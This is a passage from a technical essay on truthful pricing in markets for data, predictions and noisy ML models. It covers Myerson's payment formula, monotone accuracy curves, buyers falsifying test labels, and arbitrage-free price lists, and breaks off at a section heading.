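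Chaintreau and colleagues can keep a truthful payment rule because they assume that data about one group do not improve predictions about another. The market then splits into independent markets, each with one value and one bid. Language data may not fit this assumption. If recordings in the common language also helped the model transcribe the rare one, the firm could bid high for the common language and low for the rare one, and get some accuracy in the rare language without paying for it. Chaintreau and colleagues note that the assumption probably exaggerates how much is lost by treating groups equally.

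The values buyers place on each group also affect which data exist. In the model, sellers pay to produce data, and a word might cost $0.003 in a rare language and $0.001 in a common one. Sellers seeking profit will collect little data on groups that buyers value less or that cost more to record. The operator can require balanced data, but in a small market this may make sellers leave, which can leave the neglected group worse off. In a large and growing market, the cost of requiring balance becomes a negligible share of what participants earn.

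### Models with no single task

General-purpose language models fit the definition least well. Their developers do not know in advance what users will ask, so they have no single list Y to give the operator. Fan and colleagues' use cases include choosing a pretraining mixture. In pretraining, a language model learns from a very large body of text, and the developer must decide what share of it to take from each seller. The score is again the fall in error on held-out text. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a market in which buyers and sellers can see estimates of how much each dataset contributes to a language model's performance.

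A single score can thus stand in for a task, but someone has to choose the held-out text. A collection of medical articles might look valuable if that text is mostly medical and nearly worthless if it is mostly computer code. Pricing the score is also harder than it is for the logistics company, which can look up what a bad forecast cost it last month. A developer would have to estimate how a slightly lower error on sample text affects sales of a product with thousands of uses. Fan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming, for their main results, that everybody knows how much each buyer gains from the data. Agarwal and colleagues' definition seems much better suited to narrow forecasting tasks.

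### A buyer who falsifies its test labels

Even for a narrow task with an agreed gain function, the buyer supplies the true answers and can lower its bill by tampering with them. If it falsifies only the test data, the model's real accuracy is unaffected.

Take a task with two equally common classes, and let a be the share of cases that the model gets right. Before handing over its test data, the buyer reverses a randomly chosen share q of the labels. A share q of the model's correct predictions now look wrong, and a share q of its mistakes now look right, so

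measured accuracy = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

Subtracting the 0.5 that guessing would achieve gives

measured accuracy − 0.5 = (a − 0.5)(1 − 2q)

The measured gain is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2q. If the model is 90 per cent accurate, its true gain is 0.8. When the buyer reverses a quarter of the test labels (q = 1/4), measured accuracy falls to 70 per cent and the measured gain to 0.4, which halves any charge proportional to the gain. The buyer still receives predictions that are 90 per cent accurate, because it did not change the training labels.

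The payment rule discourages low bids because they lead to worse predictions, but this buyer has bid honestly and gets predictions of full quality. Reversing the labels shrinks the gain at every possible bid by the same factor, and the bill shrinks with it. The sellers lose half their income, while the task merely looks difficult to the operator. Agarwal and colleagues exclude this by assumption when they define truthfulness.

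This weakness is more serious for some tasks than for others. A hedge fund that wants to predict share prices cannot falsify the answers, because anyone can look them up. The designers also mention that the operator could wait for future prices and score the predictions on those. Waiting would not help with the logistics company, because only the company knows how many orders it received.

The operator can make cheating harder by taking the whole record from the buyer and then picking the test weeks at random, so that the buyer doesn't know which labels to reverse. If the buyer falsifies only the most recent weeks, expecting the operator to test on those, the operator may notice that the model does much better on held-out weeks from earlier in the record. Reversing a quarter of all the labels would avoid this difference, but it would also give the model false examples to learn from. That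 could ruin a model trained on a few dozen weeks. With many thousands of examples, the model might still learn the right pattern, because three labels in four remain correct.

### Keeping test data secret and customising models

*Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (2020) points out that if sellers earn more when a model does well on a biased test set, they have a reason to bias their own data in the same direction. Ohrimenko and colleagues therefore keep each participant's test data secret inside enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor. Data arrive encrypted, and only code that the participants have approved can decrypt them. Sellers cannot tailor their data to the test, and participants can check that the market is running the approved code.

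Cryptography can provide related guarantees. *PrivaDE* (Wong and Ciampi, 2025) lets the owner of a model and the owner of a dataset jointly calculate how useful the data would be before any sale, without either revealing its assets in full. The calculation takes less than 15 minutes even for models with millions of parameters. *ZK-Value* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let outsiders confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing the private data behind it. Each party must also commit to its data, so it cannot substitute other data later without detection.

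None of this corrects false labels. If a buyer reverses a quarter of its labels before encrypting them, the gain will be wrong even though the calculation is done correctly. The example in *ZK-Value* suggests a way to remove the buyer's motive for falsifying labels. A drug company pays a group of hospitals $1 million for patient data, and the company's test data determine only how the hospitals share the money. Since the company pays the same amount whatever the score, it has no financial reason to falsify the labels, but its payment also no longer depends on how much accuracy the data add.

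Ohrimenko and colleagues try to use the model itself to give participants a reason to describe their tasks honestly. Their market provides models instead of predictions and treats the test data as an indirect bid. A participant might submit a task for which the market adds little, pay a small fee and then use the model for a different task on which it performs much better. To prevent this, the market trains each model to do well on the stated task and badly on everyone else's tasks. A participant who misdescribes its task then receives a model that performs poorly on its real task.

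One experiment tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Ten participants each held images of two digits, such as 3 and 4, and wanted a model to recognise that pair. The training data included all ten digits, but each customised model was useful only for its own pair. Its results were mediocre on pairs that shared one of those digits, and it was useless for the rest.

This defends well against a participant who asks for the wrong task, but much less well against one who randomly reverses labels. That participant has described the right task, and the model learns it from other people's correctly labelled images. The measured accuracies of the participant's own model and the market's model both move towards 50 per cent, so the difference between them, which determines the fee, is still multiplied by 1 − 2q. The participant may lose some useful data, however, because the market leaves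 out data that contribute too little to the measured score, and false labels make every contribution look smaller.

### Checking the operator's figures

The operator has the opposite incentive, because it can charge more when the measured gain is higher. In *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work on model markets, including that of Agarwal and colleagues, for assuming that everybody can see how good a model is. They study a seller who may deliver a worse model than the buyer ordered, and a buyer who can use its own data to test the model before paying. The buyer sets a minimum number of correct test cases and rejects any model that falls below it.

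Such a test is reliable only if it has enough cases. Suppose the buyer ordered a model with 90 per cent accuracy, and the seller might deliver one with 70 per cent. With ten test cases and a pass mark of eight, the better model passes 93 per cent of the time, but the worse one passes 38 per cent. With 100 cases and a pass mark of 81, the better model passes more than 99 per cent of the time and the worse one about 1 per cent.

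The same uncertainty affects any bill based on measured accuracy. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, a test on 100 cases has a standard error of three percentage points, or $2,400 at $800 a point. A logistics company that forecasts weekly demand collects only 52 test cases a year. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* finds that in auctions where the buyer tests the delivered data, the incentive to misreport shrinks as the sample grows.

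Testing also costs money, mainly for collecting the test cases. Li and colleagues show that if a test costs more than the buyer could lose by accepting the worst model, the buyer will not test and the seller will always cheat. If testing is cheap and reliable enough, the seller cheats some of the time and the buyer tests some of the time. If the seller never cheated, the buyer would have no reason to test, and the seller could then cheat safely.

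Cheap testing does not always stop a seller from substituting a poor model for a good one. In one of the paper's examples, a poor model is worth 11 to the buyer and costs 9, a good model is worth 1,000 and costs 10, and a test costs almost nothing. The buyer should still order the poor model. If it ordered the good model and received the poor one, it would have paid 10 for something worth 11 and would have no reason to reject it. The seller knows this and always delivers the poor model. A price above 11 for the good model would help the buyer, because the buyer would then prefer to reject a poor substitute, and the threat of a test could deter the seller from sending one.

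In the market for predictions, the logistics company could similarly test the operator by withholding some weeks of demand data and scoring the forecasts for those weeks. This would reveal whether the operator had exaggerated the gain. The operator has no equivalent check on the company, because its only record of the company's orders comes from the company.

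## The payment rule that makes honest bidding best

Even when the test labels are genuine and the operator measures the gain correctly, the bill still depends on a figure that only the buyer supplies, its value of accuracy, μ. Whether the buyer reports μ honestly depends on how its bid changes what it receives and pays.

The accuracy curve, h(z), describes what the buyer receives. It is the gain from a bid of z when the prediction task and the market price stay fixed. Suppose the market price is $1,000 per percentage point, and the undegraded data would improve a logistics company's forecast by 10 points. If accuracy rises in a straight line until the bid reaches the market price, the curve is

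h(z) = 10 · min(z/1000, 1) points

A bid of $300 brings 3 points, a bid of $600 brings 6, and any bid of $1,000 or more brings all 10. Real curves bend, but this example uses a straight one to make the arithmetic easy to check.

### Charging the bid itself

Charging a company its bid multiplied by its gain in accuracy would reward it for bidding less than the gain is worth to it. A company that values each point of accuracy at $600 and bids $600 gets 6 points worth $3,600 and pays $3,600, so it is no better off. If it bids $300, it gets 3 points worth $1,800 and pays $900, which leaves it $900 better off, more than any other bid would.

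A company that values a point at $1,500 would underbid too. Its best bid is $750, which is below the market price, so the operator would degrade the data for a buyer willing to pay for full quality.

The best bid under this rule also depends on the shape of the curve. If the curve is a straight line, the best bid is half the true value, but for other curves it could be almost anything below that value. A company that has never seen the data does not know the curve, so it would have to guess.

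If the operator instead charged the market price of $1,000 for every point, a company that values a point at $600 would lose $400 on each one. It would therefore bid zero, and nobody would buy the degraded forecasts.

### Myerson's formula

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, studied a seller with a single object and several possible buyers. In his setting, a bid determines the chance of winning the object. He proved that bidders can be expected to report their values honestly only if a higher reported value never lowers that chance, and he worked out what honest bidders must then be left with. Agarwal and colleagues put accuracy in the place of the chance of winning:

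payment = b · h(b) − ∫₀ᵇ h(z) dz

The first term is the bid multiplied by the gain. The integral is a discount equal to the area under the accuracy curve between zero and the bid. For a bid of $600, that area is a triangle 600 wide and 6 high, so the discount is $1,800 and the company pays $3,600 − $1,800 = $1,800.

Here is how the two rules treat a company that values a point at $600:

| Bid | Points | Worth to the company | Bid × gain: pays | Keeps | Myerson: pays | Keeps |
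|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 3 | $1,800 | $900 | $900 | $450 | $1,350 |
| $600 | 6 | $3,600 | $3,600 | $0 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| $1,000 | 10 | $6,000 | $10,000 | −$4,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |

The company that values a point at $1,500 gets all 10 points. Its bid multiplied by the gain is $15,000 and the area under the curve is $10,000, so the company pays the difference, $5,000.

In Myerson's auction, honest bidding is best on average if the other bidders are honest too. In the data market, honest bidding is best whether or not other buyers are honest, because each buyer deals only with the operator and only has to beat a price fixed in advance.

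### Why honesty is best when the curve never falls

Under Myerson's formula, a buyer with value μ that bids b keeps

μ · h(b) − payment = (μ − b) · h(b) + ∫₀ᵇ h(z) dz

If the bid is honest, the first term is zero and the buyer keeps the whole area under the curve up to μ. Now suppose it bids more than μ. Subtracting what it keeps from what honesty would have left it gives

loss from overbidding = ∫ [h(b) − h(z)] dz, for z from μ to b

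Every z in that range is below b. If the curve never falls, h(z) is never greater than h(b), so the loss cannot be negative. For a bid below μ, the corresponding formula is

loss from underbidding = ∫ [h(z) − h(b)] dz, for z from b to μ

which cannot be negative either, because every z in the range is now above b.

In the example, raising the bid from $600 to $1,000 brings four more points, worth $2,400 to the company, but adds $3,200 to its bill, leaving it $800 worse off. Lowering the bid from $600 to $300 saves $1,350 but gives up three points worth $1,800, leaving it $450 worse off.

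The proof assumes nothing about the curve's shape except that it never falls, so a buyer can bid well without knowing which datasets the operator holds or how useful they are.

Bidding honestly is always a best choice, but other bids can do equally well. The company that values a point at $1,500 could bid $1,000 or $5,000 and get the same result, because the curve is flat between those bids.

An honest buyer also never loses money, because the area under the curve cannot be negative. Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) includes a constant term that would let the operator charge a fixed entry fee without giving anyone a reason to change a bid. But a fee can drive buyers away. A company that values a point at $300 comes out $450 ahead under the rule, so it would not pay $500 to take part.

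### Each point costs the lowest bid that would have earned it

Integration by parts turns the formula into one that is easier to interpret:

payment = ∫₀ᵇ z dh(z)

Here dh(z) is the small amount of accuracy that a buyer gains as its bid passes z, and z is the price of that amount. In the example, the buyer gains the first point as its bid rises from zero to $100, so that point costs $50 on average. The second costs $150, the third $250, and so on to $550 for the sixth, for a total of $1,800. The seventh would cost $650, so a company that values a point at $600 should not want it.

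On a graph with bids on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, the payment is the area to the left of the curve, and an honest buyer's net gain is the area under it.

The second-price auction follows the same formula. A bidder gets nothing until its bid passes the highest rival bid, then gets the whole object, so the winner pays that rival bid. A posted price also follows the formula. If the operator gave nothing for bids below $1,000 and all 10 points for bids of $1,000 or more, the company that values a point at $1,500 would pay $10,000 instead of $5,000.

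A buyer pays nothing for accuracy that a bid of zero would also have provided. If the most heavily degraded data still improved the forecast by 2 points, nobody would pay for those 2 points. This also removes much of the harm done when a gain function's zero is badly chosen, because a buyer who bid zero would still get whatever score a forecast can reach without data.

### No payment rule can rescue a falling curve

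Suppose a bid of $400 brings 5 points and a bid of $600 brings only 4. A company that values a point at $600 will bid honestly only if the 4 points cost at least $600 less than the 5. A company that values a point at $400 will bid honestly only if the 4 points cost at most $400 less, because with a larger discount it would rather bid $600. No discount meets both conditions, so no prices can make both companies bid honestly.

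The general proof takes any payment rule P and any two values a and b, with a below b. If honesty is best for both buyers, then

a · h(a) − P(a) ≥ a · h(b) − P(b)

b · h(b) − P(b) ≥ b · h(a) − P(a)

Adding the two lines cancels the payments and leaves

(b − a) · (h(b) − h(a)) ≥ 0

Since b is greater than a, h(b) must be at least h(a). A truthful market therefore needs a monotone allocation rule, whatever it charges.

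The same two inequalities also determine the payments. They require the extra charge for raising a bid from a to b to be between a times and b times the extra accuracy. Raising the bid from $590 to $600 adds a tenth of a point of accuracy, so it must cost between $59 and $60. As the steps get smaller, only one payment curve remains possible, apart from a fixed fee. An operator that wants honest bids can change the market price or the way it degrades the data, but those choices determine what buyers pay, apart from the fixed fee.

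### Better data do not always give better predictions

Agarwal and colleagues assume that more noise never improves accuracy, on the grounds that essentially all learning algorithms and accuracy measures behave this way. That claim is too strong, because practitioners sometimes add a little noise to training data on purpose to help prevent a model from memorising chance patterns in the examples. A company that bid just under the market price might then get slightly better forecasts than one that met it.

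Hiding part of the data can also help. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) collects cases in which a model gets worse with more training data, and notes that most AI researchers expect it to improve. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how common such cases are by training standard classifiers on growing portions of 72 carefully selected datasets, repeating each measurement 25 times. On about 11 per cent of the resulting curves, the error rate rose significantly at some point as the training set grew.

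Up to five of those 11 percentage points could be false alarms, although the test was strict enough to have missed some real cases. Irregular curves, a category that also includes some harmless bends, were much more common for some types of model than for others. Yan and colleagues found them for 1.5 per cent of decision trees and 3 per cent of random forests, but for 28 per cent of simple neural networks and 58 per cent of one kind of support vector machine. Rescaling the inputs removed most of the irregular curves for neural networks but did little for most other models.

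One of the patterns could easily occur in a data market. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for sorting cases into classes, tends to do worst when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of features. Suppose 50 shops each offer one feature, and the operator degrades the data by hiding whole weeks. A buyer whose bid bought 50 weeks of data might then get worse predictions than one whose bid bought 25. An operator could avoid much of this trouble by choosing its models carefully, but it would have to check that more data doesn't make their predictions worse.

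*The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) distinguishes models that get worse because of an unlucky training sample from models that get worse on average. Scores on small test samples also vary by chance, so two bids whose true accuracies differ by a tenth of a point will often rank in the wrong order.

Bad luck of this kind weakens the incentive to bid honestly less than a real fall in the curve does. A buyer that cares about its average result should still bid honestly if accuracy rises with the bid on average. The payment formula only adds and subtracts accuracies, so random errors in the scores cancel out in the average bill, though a single bill may be far too high or too low.

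A real fall in the curve gives buyers a reason to lie, but often a small one. For example, if a curve gives nothing below $300, 5 points from $300 and 4 points from $500, Myerson's formula charges $1,500 for a bid of $400 and $1,000 for a bid of $600. A company that values a point at $600 comes out $1,400 ahead if it bids honestly and $1,500 ahead if it bids $400. In general, a false bid can gain no more than the largest fall multiplied by the distance between the bid and the true value. If the largest fall were only a fifth of a point, moving a bid by $200 could gain at most $40, and the buyer would have to know where the fall was.

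The operator could also remove the falls by training models for lower bids as well and delivering the one that scores best. With a small test sample, though, a model may score best by chance.

### Two auctions that put monotonicity to the test

Monotonicity can also fail because buyers compete for the same data. *Data Auctions for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Han, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2025) studies AI companies that buy documents for their chatbots to look up and cite when answering questions. Each document goes to only one company. A company's value is a private number multiplied by its coverage, the weighted share of the database that is close enough to at least one document it owns.

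Han and colleagues find that almost all natural methods of dividing the documents are not monotone. Their simplest example has three documents, A, B and C, in a row. Owning A covers A and B, owning C covers B and C, and owning B covers all three. A greedy method assigns the documents in order, giving each to the company with the highest bid multiplied by added coverage.

Three companies bid 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The highest bidder wins A, which covers two-thirds of the database. B would now add only the remaining third for that company, so B goes to the second company, and C goes to the third. If the highest bidder lowers its bid to 0.7, it loses A to the second company but wins B, and so covers everything. (At a bid of 1 there is a tie for C, but a bid of 0.9 gives the same result without one.)

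Han and colleagues restore monotonicity by "data burning". They first solve an easier version of the problem in which companies can share documents in fractions. In that version, a company's coverage rises with its bid. They then allocate whole documents at random, using the fractions as probabilities, and sometimes withhold a company's entire allocation. They set the chance of withholding so that every company's average coverage is exactly 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of its coverage in the easier version.

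This keeps the method's worst-case guarantee but greatly reduces the total value it achieves in practice. In tests on synthetic data, news posts and images, the method without burning achieved more than 99 per cent of the highest possible total value, while the truthful method achieved 63 per cent.

The market for predictions avoids this failure because every buyer can use all the data at once. The failure would return if an operator gave each dataset to only one buyer, for instance to satisfy hedge funds that want exclusive access.

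*Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) proves monotonicity for a broad class of classifiers instead of assuming it. The bidders in its auction are people about whom a model makes predictions, such as patients awaiting a diagnosis. One model serves all of them and cannot be right about everyone, so they bid for the weight their own case gets in training.

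The theorem covers classifiers that compute a score and predict one class if it is positive and the other if it is negative. Training must minimise a weighted sum of losses, where each case's loss depends on how far its score is on the correct side of zero. Logistic regression and many support vector machines meet these conditions.

The argument resembles the proof that truthful markets need a rising curve. Let L be a person's loss under the best model when their case has weight w, and L′ their loss under the best model when it has a higher weight w′. Each model is the best for its own weight. Writing this as two inequalities and adding them cancels everyone else's losses and leaves

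(w′ − w) · (L′ − L) ≤ 0

Raising a bid cannot increase the bidder's loss or make a correct prediction wrong. The argument depends on training finding the best model for the given weights, which is realistic for logistic regression but much less so for large neural networks.

Each prediction is either right or wrong, so the integral reduces to a single number for a person with a correct prediction, who pays the lowest bid that would have secured it. Anyone who would have received a correct prediction with a bid of zero pays nothing. Sadi and colleagues prove that for many common linear methods, the number of people who pay stays below a fixed limit however large the training set grows. In their experiments, often only a handful of people paid.

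The theorem shows that a designer can sometimes guarantee monotonicity by choosing what the bid controls. It does not carry over directly to the data market, where a bid changes the quality of the data instead of the weight of an example.

### The cost of bids nobody made

To bill a company that bid $600, the operator has to know how accurate the forecast would have been at every lower bid. To find out, the operator has to degrade the data as it would for each of those bids, train a model and score it. *Single-Call Mechanisms* (2010) notes that researchers have repeatedly found payments harder to compute than the allocation.

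Agarwal and colleagues state that a fixed number of training runs is enough to calculate each bill. One way to do this without weakening the incentive to bid honestly is to offer a few fixed levels of quality. Suppose there are ten, and accuracy rises by one point each time the bid reaches another multiple of $100. The curve becomes a staircase, and the company that bids $600 pays $100 + $200 + … + $600 = $2,100. Honest bidding is still exactly optimal, and the operator needs only seven models, one for each level from zero to six.

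Random sampling reduces the work to two models. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, describe a method that Archer and co-authors introduced in 2004. The operator picks one bid z at random between zero and the real bid, trains a model for it, and charges

b · (h(b) − h(z))

If the company bids $600 and z is $100, it pays $3,000. If z is $500, it pays $600. The payment averages the correct $1,800 and never exceeds the $3,600 that the forecast is worth to the company. But the standard deviation is about $1,040, and a firm that buys a single forecast may dislike that more than a firm that buys one every week.

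Babaioff and colleagues show that one model can be enough to set the payment. The operator usually keeps the buyer's bid but occasionally replaces it with a random lower one. The buyer owes its original bid multiplied by the accuracy it receives, but gets a large refund if the operator lowered the bid.

If the operator lowers one bid in ten, the company that bids $600 pays $3,600 nine times out of ten. The tenth time, it gets a worse forecast and receives about $15,300 on average. Its net payment therefore averages about $1,700 a round for 5.7 points. Wilkens and Sivan later proved that, in the worst case, no method that runs the allocation only once can do better at limiting both the swings in payments and the loss of performance.

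Such swings may be worth accepting in online advertising, where a website cannot know whether a user would have clicked on an advertisement it never showed. But the data market's operator still has the data and can train another model, so the method with two models seems much more sensible.

A buyer also can't easily check the accuracy at lower bids. The logistics company can test the forecasts it receives, but it never sees the ones it would have received for a lower bid. If the operator falsely reported that every bid below $600 would have brought no accuracy, the bill would double to $3,600, and the company couldn't detect the lie by testing its forecasts. The operator could hand over the lower-bid forecasts for past weeks, since these have no commercial value, but it might have made them bad on purpose.

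### Why the buyer can have only one private number

Both halves of the proof rely on ordering all buyers along a line. Only one path leads from a bid of zero to a bid of $600, so the integral has only one value. The ordering also makes it enough to compare buyers two at a time.

Neither holds for a buyer with several private numbers, such as separate values for accuracy in different languages. Suppose an operator would give each of three such buyers a different forecast. The first buyer values its own forecast at $5,000, the second's at $6,000 and the third's at $3,000. The other two have the same pattern of preferences, with the second valuing the third's forecast at $1,000 more than its own, and the third valuing the first's at $1,000 more than its own.

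The operator could set prices that kept any two of them honest. If only the first two were in the market, the second forecast could cost $1,000 more than the first. With all three in the market, no prices work, because the second forecast would have to cost at least $1,000 more than the first, the third at least $1,000 more than the second, and the first at least $1,000 more than the third.

With several private numbers, the allocation has to rule out every such circle, however many buyers it contains. Economists call this cycle-monotonicity, and Babaioff and colleagues describe it as very restrictive. With one private number, a curve that never falls is enough to rule out every circle.

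Designers therefore tend to assume that everything else about the buyer is public or honestly reported. Han and colleagues treat only the overall value of coverage as private and assume that the seller can work out which topics each company cares about, partly by questioning its chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues treat only μ as private and trust the buyer to describe its task honestly.

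## Degrading data and models according to the bid

Myerson's formula works with any method of lowering quality, as long as a higher bid never leads to worse predictions. Agarwal and colleagues give one rule for degrading numerical data and another for yes-or-no data.

### Noise on numerical data

For a numerical feature such as weekly foot traffic, the operator adds a random number to every entry:

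X̃ = X + max(0, p − b) · N(0, σ²)

N(0, σ²) is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The operator multiplies this draw by how many dollars the bid is below the market price. If σ is 10 visitors, a company that bids $200 too little gets forecasts made from visitor counts that are typically off by about 2,000.

A small regression shows how degrading the data affects a forecast. Suppose weekly foot traffic has a standard deviation of 10,000 visitors, and every extra 1,000 visitors bring 20 extra orders. Traffic then typically moves demand about 200 orders from its average, and other causes move it by about 50. A company that forecast average demand every week would have a root-mean-square error of 206 orders. A regression on the true traffic counts would find the coefficient of 20 orders per 1,000 visitors and reduce the error to 50.

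Noise on the counts shrinks the coefficient:

fitted coefficient = true coefficient × variance of traffic / (variance of traffic + variance of noise)

A week with a very high noisy count is often one in which the noise happened to be positive, so demand that week is less exceptional than the count suggests. The regression therefore learns to respond less to the counts. If the market price is $1,000 and σ is 10, a bid of zero adds noise as large as the variation in traffic itself. The coefficient falls to 10 and the error rises to 150 orders. (The operator also has to add noise to the counts for the weeks it forecasts. If it trained on noisy counts but forecast from true ones, the error would be only 112.)

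If demand ranges over 1,000 orders, every ten orders of error reduces the gain by one percentage point. The table shows how many points the data add to a forecast of average demand, for three values of σ.

| Bid | σ = 10 | σ = 30 | σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| $500 | 10.4 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| $800 | 14.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| $1,000 or more | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 |

With σ at 10, a company that bids zero still gets more than a third of the full improvement, and under Myerson's formula that part is free. With σ at 100, the curve works almost like a posted price. A company that bids $1,000 gets the same forecast in all three cases but pays about $5,000, $10,500 or $13,900, because its discount is the area under the curve. Agarwal and colleagues fix the noise in advance and leave the most profitable way of degrading data to future work.

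The formula uses the same σ for every feature, which cannot work if the features have different units. If σ is 10, a bid $100 below the price adds noise of 1,000 visitors to the traffic counts and 1,000 degrees to the temperatures. The operator would have to put all the features on a common scale first.

Overlapping features weaken the noise too. If 50 shops record much the same traffic and the operator draws separate noise for each, the regression can average across the shops, which divides the noise by about seven. A σ of 100 then works like a σ of 14. Low bidders would get better forecasts as more such shops joined, unless the operator kept raising σ.

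### Hiding yes-or-no entries

For a feature made up of ones and zeros, the operator keeps each entry with probability min(b/p, 1), where b is the bid and p is the market price, and otherwise replaces it with a zero. For example, a calendar might have a 1 for every week in which a shop held a sale. If a company bids 60 per cent of the market price, each 1 has a 60 per cent chance of being kept.

The zeros stay as they were, and an erased 1 looks the same as a real 0, so the model gets false entries instead of gaps. Any remaining 1 is correct, but if the shop held sales in half of all weeks, 29 per cent of the zeros are now erased 1s.

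This rule erases everything when the bid is zero, so buyers get nothing for free. When one such feature predicts a yes-or-no outcome, with both answers equally common and the feature equally reliable for each, the gain in accuracy is proportional to the bid. A bid of 60 per cent of the price brings 60 per cent of the full gain. This is the linear accuracy curve used earlier to work through Myerson's formula.

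When sellers' data overlap, the gain no longer rises in a straight line with the bid. Suppose two sellers offer identical calendars, the operator masks them separately, and a buyer bids 60 per cent of the price. A sale disappears only if it is masked in both copies, which happens 16 per cent of the time, so the buyer gets 84 per cent of the gain.

### Noise on a finished model

The operator damages the data before training, so it needs a new training run for each level of quality. Chen, Koutris and Kumar (2018), in *Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace*, add the noise after training instead. A broker trains the best model it can on a seller's dataset once, then sells copies with Gaussian noise added to their parameters (in a regression, the coefficients). At noise level δ, each of the model's d parameters gets noise of variance δ/d, so the copy's expected squared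 distance from the best model is δ.

Buyers receive the model itself, which suits different customers from the logistics company. *Modern Data Pricing Models* (Miao, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a property investor who wants a model of house prices for a newly developing district more than the sales records behind it. The seller's records already contain the prices the model has to predict, and the investor can supply the details of the houses. The logistics company could do little with such a model, because no seller has its demand record to train on and the company would need fresh foot-traffic counts every week to use the model.

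The broker shows the buyer a curve of price against expected error. The buyer picks a point on the curve, or states a maximum error or a budget, instead of submitting a bid.

Chen and colleagues prove that adding more noise to a model's parameters raises its expected error whenever the error is a convex function of those parameters. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so moving a random distance in a random direction from any point raises its value on average or leaves it unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues have to assume the corresponding property for noisy data.

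The theory covers models with strictly convex training objectives, which have a single lowest point, such as linear regression, logistic regression and linear support vector machines. It does not cover neural networks, because their error rises and falls many times as the parameters change, so a random change to a trained network's parameters might reduce its error.

### Averaging cheap versions

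A seller of noisy versions has to set prices that prevent what economists call arbitrage, where a buyer combines cheap versions into the equivalent of a better one for less than its price. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a seller adds noise to a forecast of next month's sales and charges 500 for a version with noise of variance 1 and 200 for one with variance 2. A buyer can purchase the cheaper version twice and average the two forecasts. If the two draws of noise are independent, averaging halves the variance to 1, so the buyer gets the equivalent of the better version for 400.

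Any two versions can be combined in this way, with more weight on the less noisy one. The calculation is simplest in terms of precision, x = 1/δ, because the precisions of independent versions add up. Chen and colleagues prove that a price list is free of arbitrage exactly when it meets two conditions:

price(x₁) ≤ price(x₂) whenever x₁ ≤ x₂

price(x₁ + x₂) ≤ price(x₁) + price(x₂)

In the example, the version with variance 2 has precision ½ and costs 200, so the version with precision 1 can cost at most 400. In general, doubling the precision can at most double the price.

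Buyers care about prediction errors more than about precision. When the error function is strictly convex, each expected error corresponds to exactly one level of noise, so the broker can convert one to the other and apply the same conditions.

### Choosing the most profitable prices

Chen and colleagues assume that the seller knows from market research how many buyers want each version and what they would pay. In their example, four equally large groups of buyers want versions of precision 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively.

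| Precision | Worth to its buyers | Best arbitrage-free price | Price from the fast method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 280 | 250 | 225 |
| 4 | 350 | 300 | 300 |

The seller cannot charge every group its full value. A buyer of the third version could get the same precision by combining the first two for 250, and a buyer of the fourth could get it by combining two copies of the second for 300. Under these limits, the seller charges the prices in the third column and earns an average of 200 per buyer.

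The number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of versions. Chen and colleagues prove that finding the best prices is coNP-hard, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. They therefore require that the price per unit of precision never rise as precision rises, which is a stricter but simpler condition. In the example, the second version costs 75 per unit, so the third can cost at most 225. Average revenue falls by 3 per cent, to 193.75.

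The stricter condition reduces the seller's revenue by at most half. A buyer can match a version of precision x by combining copies of a cheaper version of precision y. This takes x/y copies, rounded up, and rounding up at most doubles the number. An arbitrage-free price can therefore be at most twice what the stricter condition allows.

An algorithm can then find the best prices by considering the versions in order of precision. For each version, it can charge what the version is worth to its buyers, but that limits the price per unit of precision for all more precise versions. It compares this with giving up those buyers to keep the limit higher. If an earlier version's limit is already below what the version is worth, the algorithm charges the limit instead. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of versions.

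Chen and colleagues tested the noise on six datasets, two of them simulated, using linear regression on three and logistic regression on the other three. They generated 2,000 noisy models at each noise level. Average test error fell as precision rose in every case, even when they measured error as the share of wrong classifications, which is not a convex function. The error fell steeply at first and then slowly, so the last improvements in accuracy required much larger increases in precision.

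In simulated markets, the fast method earned almost as much as an exact search and ran several orders of magnitude faster. It also earned up to 81.2 times as much as simpler pricing schemes. That figure depends heavily on the comparison, because one scheme charged every buyer the highest value that any buyer placed on a model, which prices out nearly all of them. In the four-version example, the fast method earns about 1.4 times as much as the best single price, which is 280 and earns 140 per buyer.

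### A price list and a bid leave different gaps

The calculation also assumes that each group wants only one version. If a buyer values the fourth version at 350 and the second at 250, and the prices are 300 and 150, the buyer gains 50 from the fourth version but 100 from the second. The buyer therefore chooses the second, and the seller receives 150 instead of 300, even though nobody has combined versions.

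The bidding design deals with this problem. Each bid determines one level of accuracy and one bill, so the rules amount to a price list that the buyer never sees. With σ at 10 in the foot-traffic example, a buyer can get 5.6 points for free, 10.4 for about $1,300, 14.3 for about $3,800 or 15.6 for about $5,000. Under Myerson's formula, a buyer that bids honestly gets the item on this list that suits it best. But the formula only compares single purchases, so it doesn't stop a buyer from combining several.

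In Wu and colleagues' model, no buyer may prefer another version, or any bundle of versions, to the one the seller intended for it. They prove that the most profitable prices under this requirement are hard even to approximate in general, but give a workable method for markets with only a few types of buyer and a few possible actions.

To set its price list, Chen and colleagues' broker also has to know the demand for every version before it opens, while the operator in the bidding design can start without knowing any buyer's value. With the price list, however, buyers can see what they will pay for a given accuracy, which a logistics company bidding for an unknown forecast cannot.

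### Coming back with low bids

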